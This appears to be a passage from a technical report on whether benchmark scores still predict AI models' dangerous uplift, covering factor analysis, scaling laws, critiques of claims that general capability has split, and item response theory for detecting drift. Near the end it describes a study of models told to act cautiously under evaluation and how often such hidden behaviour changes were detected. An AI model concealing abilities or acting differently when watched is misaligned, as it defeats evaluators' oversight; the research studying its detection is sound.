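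The benchmark-specific part of a score includes real skill as well as error. If only one test in the table requires practical laboratory judgement, factor analysis cannot distinguish that skill from the test's marking errors and puts both in the specific part. An analyst who kept only the shared factors would then discard the measurement most closely related to harm. Including at least three different tests of each dangerous skill gives the analysis a chance to find a factor for it.

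Factor analysis has a better theoretical case than principal component analysis (PCA), but there is little evidence that it predicts better. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and predicted each subtask's scores from the other 18. The average squared error was 1.16 for a factor model that included model size and 1.47 for PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.64).

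### Observational scaling laws

Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. Fitting one usually requires a series of models trained in the same way, which few researchers can afford. Ruan and colleagues used existing public models instead and proposed what they called observational scaling laws, which consist of three equations:

benchmark result ≈ γ · S

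S ≈ θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

logit(E) ≈ β · S + α

S is a short list of the model's capabilities, C is its training compute and E is its error rate on some harder task. The dot means multiplying each capability by a weight and adding the results. In the first equation, simple benchmark results are mixtures of a few capabilities. In the second, those capabilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate that depends on the model's family, f. A family is a set of models that share a training recipe, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. The third equation predicts the error rate on the harder task from the same capabilities, using an S-shaped curve.

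To test the first equation, Ruan and colleagues ran a PCA on the scores of 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. For the second equation, within each family they examined, the first component had an R-squared above 0.9 with the logarithm of compute.

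They tested the third equation on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model takes many actions in a row. They fitted the equation to the weaker 90% of instruction-tuned models, then used it to predict the remaining models' scores from simple benchmarks. The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate on both collections, and programming scores contributed much to the predictions. However, the held-out group contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench, and only GPT-4 for AgentBoard.

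This result supports using proxies in general. If a harder task depends on the same few capabilities as benchmarks that are easier to run, developers can predict a model's score on the task without running it. Replacing the harder task with novice uplift would give a baseline relationship that predicts uplift from S instead of from a single score. But AgentBench and AgentBoard are automated tests with no human participants, so accurate predictions on them do not show that the third equation would hold for uplift.

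The approach assumes that all families share the same dimensions. Only the second equation has a subscript f, so families may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. But it assumes that two models with the same S will do equally well on the harder task, however their developers trained them. The 77 models included families trained mainly on code, such as StarCoder, which makes this a reasonably varied test. However, the study dates from 2024, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models for reasoning and long practical tasks. If such training adds a skill that the benchmarks used to estimate S do not measure, the third equation will underestimate the new models.

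### Why the published percentages differ

Later analyses also found one dominant dimension, but their estimates of its size differ. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a PCA of the data behind its capabilities index.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Missing scores | Largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, PCA | 77 base models | 8 | Under 1%, filled using components | Nearly 80% of all variance |
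| Epoch AI, PCA | Models with at least 8 scores | From 2023 or later | Filled from the 5 most similar cases | About 50% of all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, factor analysis | 156 models | 10 | Not stated | 75% of all variance |
| Kearns, factor analysis | 4,395 open models | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Incomplete models dropped | 72% of shared variance |

Part of the disagreement comes from the method, because the same data can give several correct figures. If every pair among ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance. A factor analysis of the same data gives one factor that explains 70% of the total variance, or 100% of the shared variance.

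The choice of models matters more. Benchmark scores correlate less strongly across similar models, an effect called range restriction, so the first component explains less of the variance. If range restriction reduced the correlation in the example from 0.7 to 0.4, the first component's share would fall from 73% to 46%. The 77 base models ranged from very small to very large, which probably contributed to the 80% figure.

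The choice of benchmarks and the number of missing scores also affect how much variance the first component explains. Kearns's subtasks are all multiple-choice questions from one collection, whereas Epoch AI's table includes video, computer use and advanced mathematics. In a separate analysis of benchmark pairs, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which would give a first component explaining about 75% of the variance for 15 benchmarks with complete scores. The first component in Epoch's PCA explained only half, perhaps because the PCA used a wider set of benchmarks and had many missing scores to fill in.

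The number of dimensions depends just as much on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. It chose the number using Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, and by requiring the factors to account for 85% of the variance. In a table of random data that size, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3, and well over a dozen would exceed 1. Some of the eight factors may therefore be noise, though the larger number of tasks also made the analysis more likely to find real differences.

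There is therefore no standard percentage for judging a new result. A developer that measured 60% this year could not conclude from Ruan and colleagues' 80% that the general dimension had weakened. It would need its own earlier figure, from similar models and the same benchmarks, with missing scores filled in the same way.

### How much of the first dimension is model size

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for a model's parameter count. In his data, size accounts for 47% of the variation in that factor. He fitted his structured capabilities model, which lets size influence the factors directly, to logit-transformed scores and found three factors instead of one large one. These account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He concludes that the general factor was "illusory".

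Kearns's own results suggest a weaker conclusion. When he used the logit transformation but left out model size, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so including size did not cause the dominant factor to split. He also removed the effect of size from each subtask before looking for components, which lowered the largest eigenvalue from 11.7 to 9.3 out of a total of 19, or from about 62% of the variance to 49%. Size explains some of the first dimension, but models of the same size still differ in something general.

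A dimension that tracks model size can still be useful, because larger models tend to be more capable. But a benchmark and uplift may have risen together only because both rose with size. If developers then improve models mainly through new training methods, benchmark scores could stop tracking uplift. Analysts could check for this by comparing models of similar size, but companies rarely publish the size of their strongest models, so the structured capabilities model is hard to apply to the models that matter most.

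### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, but its weights had a clear pattern. They were positive for tests of office work and computer use, and negative for tests of video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch called the component "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's focus on coding and agents.

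The component is relevant to why one dimension dominates, for which Epoch gives two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each require their own work, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

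Whether a proxy stays accurate when training changes depends on which explanation is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uplift in percentage points is 0.2 × general ability + 0.3 × skill at coaching novices, and that the two abilities have always been equal. A benchmark that measures only general ability then predicts uplift perfectly, as 0.5 × score. Now a developer trains a model specifically to coach people through laboratory work. If the contingent explanation is right, coaching skill could rise from 60 to 90 while general ability stayed at 60. The benchmark would still predict 30 points of uplift, but actual uplift would be 39. If the deep explanation is right, coaching skill could not improve by itself, so the benchmark score would rise too and the prediction would remain accurate.

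A contingent world could also produce false alarms. Few customers pay for help with weapons, so purely harmful skills might lag behind benchmark scores, especially if developers removed the relevant training data. The skills most likely to improve faster than a proxy benchmark score would be those with a legitimate market, such as troubleshooting experiments or finding software flaws.

Epoch AI warns that its general capabilities index may give low scores to highly specialized models that are very capable in their field. It also publishes a separate cyber index, which includes hacking benchmarks left out of the general one. Since both use the same scale, a model whose cyber score is well above its general score is stronger at hacking than expected for its overall ability.

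Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, but that training might also generalize well. Epoch proposes finding an unusual benchmark that models were not trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unusual skills look more independent of the general dimension than they are.

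Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests, gave them to ten models, and compared the scores with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with that average, as the deep explanation would predict. But for one part of the testing, in which models had to complete a pattern of images, the correlation was only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% interval for that figure runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so the pattern test could be almost unrelated to general ability or follow it fairly closely.

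## Testing whether those dimensions have changed

After finding a dominant dimension, analysts can check whether it still dominates among newer models. If general ability has split into separate skills, a baseline fitted to older models may no longer apply. The best-known claim of such a split is based on very few models, and the choice of models could explain most of the apparent change.

### Quantities to compare

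In this example with invented numbers, an analyst runs the same four benchmarks on an older and a newer group of models. The fourth benchmark is the proxy for harm potential.

| Quantity | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 3.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 |
| First component's share of variance | 85% | 65% |
| Effective dimensionality | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Benchmark weights in the first component | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.50, 0.38 |
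| Proxy's loading on the first component | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Effective dimensionality is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and 4 if four components account for equal shares. For the older models it is 4²/11.7, or about 1.4.

The angle between the two first components measures how differently they weight the benchmarks, from 0 degrees for the same mixture to 90 degrees for unrelated ones. Its cosine is the sum of the products of each benchmark's old and new weights, which is 0.99 here, so the angle is about 8 degrees.

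The share of the proxy's variance that the first component explains, which is the square of the proxy's loading, falls from 85% to 38%. A large change in the proxy can therefore accompany a rotation of only 8 degrees. The loading is the most direct measure of whether the proxy has changed, because the other quantities can change when only the other benchmarks have. Analysts should calculate the component without the proxy and then correlate the two, since any benchmark correlates to some extent with a total that includes it.

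Analysts can also subtract the part of each score that the first component predicts and correlate the residuals. If two biology tests have strongly correlated residuals, they share something besides general ability. But the average residual correlation is not zero even when the benchmarks share only general ability. If the first component is an equal average of K benchmarks, each model's residuals sum to zero, so a model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must score below it on others. The average residual correlation is then about −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks.

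### Measurement invariance

These comparisons are easiest to interpret if a benchmark measures the same thing in both groups, a property that psychologists call measurement invariance. The formal test starts from an equation for each benchmark:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error.

The analyst first fits the equation separately to each group of models, requiring only that each benchmark belong to the same dimension in every group. The analyst then adds restrictions one at a time, making the loadings equal across groups, then the intercepts, then the size of the errors. After each step, a likelihood-ratio test shows whether the new restriction has made the fit significantly worse. Unequal loadings correspond to a change in slope, unequal intercepts to a shift in level, and unequal errors to growing scatter.

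There are good reasons to expect the test to fail for language models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that factor models assume the same loadings for every test-taker, although LLMs have a wide variety of architectures. *Position* (2025) gives the example of fine-tuning a model on legal questions, which could raise its score on MMLU, a broad exam that includes law, without making the model more intelligent in general. The paper therefore rejects the idea that MMLU measures the same thing in models with different fine-tuning, though it accepts that the exam can still rank them.

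The full test needs far more models than most developers have released. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled public scores for 84 models from 13 developers. OpenAI had 20 models in the table, and three developers had only one each. A more practical version tests the proxy alone. The analyst estimates each model's ability from the other benchmarks, then fits

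proxy score = a + b × ability + c × group + d × ability × group,

where group is 0 for older models and 1 for newer ones. A clear value of c indicates a shift in level, and a clear value of d indicates a change in slope. The groups can also be broader than a single developer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table has 51 reasoning models and 31 others, which is enough to detect a fairly large difference. The weakness of this version is that it relies on the other benchmarks. If a new training method raises scores on all of them without raising ability, c and d can both stay near zero.

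### Krakauer's evidence for a split

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. He calls the first principal component G, after the general factor g in human intelligence research. For the main comparison, he took the 22 models with complete scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), and divided them into periods.

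| Period | Models | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as reported | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer concludes that G peaked while developers were all training larger models in much the same way, then declined as they began to specialize in reasoning, tools and code. Even 64% is above the 40% to 60% he gives as typical of human tests, so the claim is only that generality has weakened.

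The last period adds almost nothing to the case. With only four models, at most three eigenvalues can be non-zero, because subtracting each benchmark's mean removes one, so the first component holds at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. With random numbers, it would hold a little over 60% on average, about the same as the 64% he reports. The only hint that the four benchmarks are still related is that their correlations average +0.43, about 1.8 standard errors above what random numbers would give.

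The second eigenvalue for that period is also on the wrong scale. The eigenvalues of four standardized benchmarks sum to 4, so a first eigenvalue that explains 64% of the variance is 2.56, and adding the reported 1.88 gives 4.44. The software probably divided by n when standardizing the scores and by n − 1 when calculating the variances, which multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1), or 4/3 for four models. The appendix supports this explanation, because its second eigenvalues for the two middle periods are smaller by almost exactly that factor.

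Rescaling matters because Krakauer applies Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. In the earliest period, rescaling lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83, so the second component no longer passes. In the last period, it still passes with an eigenvalue of 1.41, but the three non-zero eigenvalues sum to 4 and so average 1.33, which means random scores would often pass too. Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a second factor.

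The evidence for the fall from 92% to 80% is stronger, but still weak. A rough calculation that assumes equal correlations within each period gives 95% intervals of about 77% to 98% for the eight earlier models and 48% to 94% for the seven later ones. The difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

### Did developers diverge, or did the models get closer?

Krakauer argues that the decline must be real because models released within a few months of each other share little upward trend. To check this, he removed the linear time trend from the scores of all 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks (the same four plus GPQA Diamond). The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, the same as for the mid-2024 models alone on those benchmarks. He takes this as evidence that the field is less unified now than in 2023.

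But the 77% for all 19 models averages over every period, so it cannot show that the later models differ from the earlier ones. Removing the trend also removes much of the difference between weak and strong models, and this narrower range of ability lowers correlations (range restriction). Range restriction could also explain the fall between periods. If the mid-2024 models had about half the earlier models' spread of ability, the average correlation would drop from 0.90 to 0.73, the entire drop Krakauer reports, with no change in the relationships.

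Saturation could have the same effect. Between the two periods, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. When models differ by only a point or two on an easy test, standardizing within the period gives those differences the same variance as a 40-point spread on a harder test, and much of what the analyst then correlates is noise.

### Expanding windows and short windows

Krakauer also used an expanding window, adding models in order of release and recalculating the components each time. By this measure, G barely declined on four benchmarks. The first component's share stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%, while the second component's share grew only from 3.1% to 3.9%.

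An expanding window can miss a recent change. In an invented example, 18 older models average 50 on each of two benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.90. Four new models average 85 on both, with a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of zero. Adding the new models raises the overall correlation to 0.93, because the gap between old and new models is much larger than the differences among the new ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of the same effect.

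A short window excludes the old models, but the few that remain are close together in ability, so one unusual score can change the result a lot. Short windows therefore tend to exaggerate recent change, whereas expanding windows tend to hide it because they keep the old models. An analyst should not choose a window because it supports the preferred conclusion. Using windows with the same number of models and a similar spread of ability avoids most of both problems.

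The expanding-window results are also numerically inconsistent. Krakauer reports that effective dimensionality on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived, but effective dimensionality cannot exceed 1 divided by the square of the first component's share. With a share of 90%, the limit is 1.23, which is also the value he gives in his discussion. The 1.9 may come from an earlier version of the data. Without it, there is no sign of a new dimension in this window.

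### Rotation and change points

With four benchmarks, adding a model to the window never moved the direction of the first component by more than 0.57 degrees. With five benchmarks, adding DeepSeek V3 moved it by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer calls the most consequential result in the paper. Most other additions with five benchmarks moved it by between 1 and 3 degrees.

A rotation of 6.4 degrees is small. With five roughly equal weights of 0.45, it could raise a single weight to at most about 0.54. When Krakauer dropped each model in turn from the full set, removing DeepSeek V3 moved the component by 5.6 degrees. The 6.4-degree step is slightly larger, but the window held fewer models when V3 joined, so each had more influence. The rotation looks like the effect of one unusual model rather than a change in the field. An analyst should check V3's scores before interpreting it, especially because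 Amin's table had the wrong GPQA score for V3.

Krakauer suggests that G rotated because tools such as code interpreters now handle procedural work. This explanation is hard to reconcile with his statement that the benchmarks test models without tools.

Krakauer also applied cumulative sum tests to the expanding window, comparing each result with 10,000 random reorderings. The tests indicated a change point in early 2024, both for the first component's share (P = 0.004) and for the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second (P < 0.001). He warns that successive values share all but one of their models and that the test does not distinguish a steady trend from a structural change. This overlap alone could produce these P values. A running average of coin tosses also changes slowly, and randomly reordering the averages removes that smoothness, so the original sequence looks exceptional even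 when the coin has not changed.

The parallel analysis in the appendix is more reliable. Krakauer made the random tables by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times. The first eigenvalue exceeded the 99th percentile of the shuffled results in all seven analyses. No second eigenvalue reached the 95th percentile, not even the 1.49 from nine models on six benchmarks, where the 95th percentile was 1.92. The last period had too little data to test. These results support one general dimension in 2023 and in mid-2024 and give no evidence of a second. They do not test whether the first became weaker, because they only compare it with what unrelated benchmarks would produce.

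### Apparent trade-offs between skills

After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But his first component is nearly an equal average of the five benchmarks, so removing it would produce an average residual correlation of about −0.25 even if models improved on every benchmark.

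The residual correlation is +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, so there may be a group of hard reasoning tests and a group of more routine ones. Most of this pattern comes from the second component, which did not pass the parallel analysis.

Krakauer's best evidence that the pattern changed is that the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from +0.92 in early 2023–24 to +0.13 in mid-2024. With seven models in each period, an ordinary test of that difference gives a P value of about 0.04. But with ten pairs of benchmarks to compare, at least one difference this large would appear by chance about one time in three.

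### Two dimensions or four

Larger and more recent tables of benchmark scores still have a dominant first dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor among 156 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used data up to May 2026 to analyze groups of models with complete scores on the same benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance for 42 models on four benchmarks and 78% for 11 models on seven. These models cover a wide range of ability, so the strongest ones could still vary along more than one dimension.

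They also hid some of the scores in the table and predicted them with different numbers of dimensions, and two worked best. To check whether newer models needed more, they estimated the dimensions from older models and used them to predict the newer models' remaining scores. Two still worked best. This tests stability better than the share of variance does, because if a new dimension had mattered for many benchmarks, using more than two should have improved the predictions. However, it would not reveal a skill that only one or two benchmarks measure.

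A four-dimension version of Epoch's capabilities index, published in 2026, seems to contradict this. Its dimensions are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests, and it predicts left-out scores much better than a one-dimension version. This is partly because the table includes people as well as models. Most people do well on abstract puzzles and badly on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite, and a single scale can't fit both patterns.

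The four dimensions also depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the table is filled in, about six scores per test-taker, and repeated runs without extra assumptions found different dimensions. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new model in a series tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently.

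The dimension for older question-answering tests shows how a table can appear to gain a dimension when models have not changed. Researchers last ran the benchmarks most typical of this dimension on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so it partly reflects when researchers stopped using them. The second dimension in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table may have the same problem because the benchmarks at one end are mostly older than those at the other. The four-dimension index is fitted to all periods at once, so it describes how test-takers differ and is not evidence that the structure has changed over time.

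### Predicting performance on agent tasks

The number of dimensions matters for safety mainly if it affects how well benchmarks predict dangerous performance. A dominant dimension could weaken without affecting those predictions, and a new skill that no benchmark measures could make them much worse without changing any dimension. Agent tasks are a useful check because they are closer to carrying out an attack than exam questions are.

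In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks from short questions that are cheap to run. From 19 ordinary benchmarks, they chose questions that tended to separate good agents from bad ones, then fitted a regression to the answers. When they left out one model at a time and predicted its scores, the average error was under 4 percentage points, and the method ranked about 85% of pairs of models correctly.

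That suggests agent performance still depends on skills that simpler tests measure. But the 19 benchmarks contain about 60,000 questions, so with only 13 models, many questions will match the agent scores by chance. Leaving out one model at a time guards against this if the questions are selected again each time. It does not show whether the predictions would hold for a new developer's models, because any models closely related to the one left out stay in the data.

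*APTBench* (2025) reports that general benchmark scores are poor predictors of agent performance. The two findings are compatible. *APTBench* used total scores on general tests such as MMLU, which differed little between models even though the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60. Song and colleagues could pick out the individual questions that still separated models, and Ruan and colleagues' accurate predictions for GPT-4 came from an earlier period, when general scores were more spread out. *APTBench* also found that a few models did well on every type of agent benchmark, and suggests there may be a general agent ability. If so, a developer could raise it without changing general test scores much.

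Changes in scaffolding complicate the comparison. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks from task features, such as test cases and surrounding code, and from the language model and scaffold as separate inputs. It reports meaningful predictions for model and scaffold combinations absent from its data. Analysts who record the two separately can check whether a surprising result recurs with the same model or with the same scaffold.

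The most realistic test is to predict the scores of newly released models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models, using only data from before each model's release plus a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians are too low because they include the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest error among the 15 actual predictions. The test also stops at GPT-5.1, so it does not cover the models released in 2026.

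### A practical procedure

The analyst should choose the benchmarks before seeing the new results, and run the same versions with the same settings on every model. If a benchmark is saturated for the newer models, the analyst must drop it from the analysis of both the newer and older groups. Otherwise a change in the list of benchmarks could look like a change in the models.

The analyst next matches an older and a newer window on the number of models and their spread of ability, then compares the quantities in the first table, giving most weight to the proxy's loading. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the analyst subtracts each window's average scores from its models' scores, randomly reassigns the models to the two windows and recalculates the difference. With windows of eight and seven models, there are 6,435 possible assignments, so a computer can try them all. The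 test treats related models as independent, so its P value will usually be too small.

Leaving out one model family at a time shows how much the result depends on any one of them. Suppose the first component's share falls from 85% to 65%, but only to 82% without one developer's models. Most of the drop then comes from that developer's models. It may still be important, because that developer could be the first to train a skill that the benchmarks miss. Its strongest model would be a good choice for the next anchor study.

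The most relevant test is the prediction error on agent tasks for a family left out of the fit. For example, an analyst with eight older families might leave out each in turn and find average errors between −6 and +5 points. A new family then scores 9 points higher than predicted. If nothing had changed, the new family would have the largest positive error of the nine about one time in nine. That is weak evidence by scientific standards, and reaching the 5% level would require 19 older families. But the prediction was too low, which makes the new family look less capable than it is, and an analyst who waited for 19 families would probably learn of the change too late.

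The analyst should report signed errors, calculated only on hidden scores, and include the largest ones, because the median can stay small while the benchmarks badly underestimate one dangerous model. A large positive error on agent tasks is a reason to bring forward an anchor study, even if the first component has not changed. If the first component has weakened but the agent predictions are as accurate as before, the analyst can reasonably keep the baseline until the next scheduled anchor, provided the agent tasks include the skills an attacker would need.

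## Reading drift from individual test items

A benchmark's total score can stay the same while the pattern of right and wrong answers changes a great deal. If a new model correctly answers ten more questions about cell culture than its predecessor and ten fewer about taxonomy, their scores are equal, but the new model may be more useful to a novice in a laboratory. Analysts can see such changes if they keep the answer to every question, or item. Their main tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams.

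### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory estimates the ability of each model and the properties of each item together, from a table of right and wrong answers. A widely used version has two parameters per item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 82% when a is 1.5 but only 62% when a is 0.5. Multiple-choice tests sometimes need a third parameter for guessing, because a model that picks answers at random still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

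Analysts usually set the ability scale so that the models in their data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A unit of ability therefore has no meaning outside that group of models. *BRIDGE* (2026) gives the scale a meaning by tying item difficulty to the time people take to complete each task. Tying the scale to harm potential would require anchor studies.

### Saturation as a loss of information

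If a model has probability P of answering an item correctly, the item's information about the model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table uses a = 1.5.

| Model's ability minus item's difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
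|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.563 | 45 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.336 | 75 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.102 | 246 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.024 | 1,023 |

An item that is three units too easy or too hard for a model carries about 1/23 as much information as a well-matched one. A benchmark is saturated for a given model when its items together carry too little information at that model's ability, whatever the total score. A test on which strong models score 85% may still separate them if the remaining 15% of items are merely hard, but not if those items have wrong answer keys. An analyst who plots total information against ability can see saturation coming before scores reach the ceiling.

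Discrimination matters even more than the table suggests, because the formula squares it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. The most discriminating items would then carry about a hundred times as much information as the least discriminating, with each item evaluated at the ability level that matches its difficulty.

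### Items that favour some models over others

Under the two-parameter formula, a model with higher ability has a better chance of answering each item correctly, and two models with equal ability have the same chance. An item shows differential item functioning when models of equal overall ability have different chances on it. Item drift is differential item functioning over time, when an item becomes easier or harder for new models than it was for old models of the same ability.

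The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares newer models with older ones within each band. Suppose that in one band, 6 of 10 newer models answer an item correctly, compared with 3 of 10 older ones. The odds of a correct answer are 1.5 for the newer models and 0.43 for the older ones, a ratio of 3.5. If the ratio is similar in the other bands, the item has probably become easier for newer models for some reason other than general ability.

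Analysts can also estimate the items' difficulty separately in each group. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this for translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested every other item for a shift. (Psychologists call the stable items "anchor items", which are unrelated to anchor studies.) The same method would work with release dates in place of languages. On a mathematics test in 11 languages, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift in difficulty is therefore easier to interpret as drift than a change in discrimination.

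Both methods detect only relative changes. If a new training method makes every item easier by the same amount, the estimated ability rises and no item stands out.

### A cluster of surprising answers

Suppose a 200-question biology test includes ten hard items on one method of DNA assembly, each with a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model with an ability of 0.5 has an 18% chance on each, so it should get about two right. A new model's answers to the other 190 items put its ability at 0.5 too, but it gets eight of the ten right. The six extra answers raise its total by 3 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of a 200-question score near 50%, so the total looks normal. But the chance of getting eight or more right by luck is about 1 in 26,000.

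That figure assumes the ten answers are independent given the model's ability, which is optimistic for questions on one technique. It also assumes the analyst defined the groups of items beforehand. If the analyst checks 20 groups, the chance that at least one would look this odd is still only about 1 in 1,300.

Such a cluster could have several causes. If the answers leaked, the model should do well on the original questions but not on paraphrases of them. If the model gained a new tool, such as a program that searches DNA sequences, it should improve on all the items the tool can handle and lose that advantage without it. If the model was trained narrowly on one method, it should also do well on newly written questions about that method. In that case the skill is real, and a 3-point gain in the total score could greatly understate its effect. With the slope of 0.38 from the earlier example,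 the predicted uplift would be only 1.1 points, yet many novices in the Active Site trial went wrong at this kind of planning.

Comparing groups of models is a less reliable way to find leaked items. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that analysts rarely know which models have seen an item. Sorting models by training date does not solve this problem, because newer models are more capable as well as more likely to have seen the item. Comparing one model's answers to two wordings of the same item avoids the problem.

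An analyst who has no groups in mind can look for them with the method in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026). The method places models and items on a shared map, where a model is less likely to succeed on items far from it. Because any clusters on the map come from a search, the analyst should check them on new items.

Unexpected failures can be just as informative, especially if a model is hiding an ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then measured how improbable each model's pattern of answers was for its estimated ability. At a false alarm rate of 10%, this method caught at least 90% of runs in which models changed their behaviour on only part of the test, but only 35% of runs in which they changed it throughout. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier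 estimate caught 84% of the runs with changes throughout. The benchmark measured refusals of harmful requests rather than dangerous skills, and a model trained to evade such checks might be much harder to catch.

### How many models the estimates need

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding items to a test made estimates of models' abilities more accurate but generally did little to improve estimates of the items' difficulty and discrimination. Each new item has its own unknown difficulty and discrimination, and each model provides only one answer to it.

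Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 frontier models on eight biology benchmarks, which is a large number of models for this field. For an item of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1.5, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is about 0.31 units with 27 models, and would be 0.11 with 192 models and 0.05 with 1,000. All of these errors would be larger if the models' abilities and the item's discrimination also had to be estimated, as they do in practice. Justen ran each benchmark ten times per model, which shows how consistently a model answers but does not increase the number of models.

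Groups of items are much more useful than single items for detecting drift among frontier models. Comparing 27 older models with 10 newer ones gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 1.6 units in one item, which is enough to raise a model's chance of success from 50% to 92%. If ten related items all shift together, the same comparison can detect a shift of about 0.5 units, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 69%.

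With few models, some estimates have no finite value. If an item happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite, and if every model passes it, its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of that discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. So even with nearly 200 models, an analyst who picked the items with the highest estimated discrimination would be choosing them partly by luck.

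Some published analyses use far fewer models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the properties of 41,871 items from 12 models. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 patterns of right and wrong answers, so many items must share a pattern, and the answers can't distinguish those items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods, including the type of neural network Zhou and colleagues used, in simulations under 18,000 conditions. The methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable results for items and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed, and both are usually true of frontier models.

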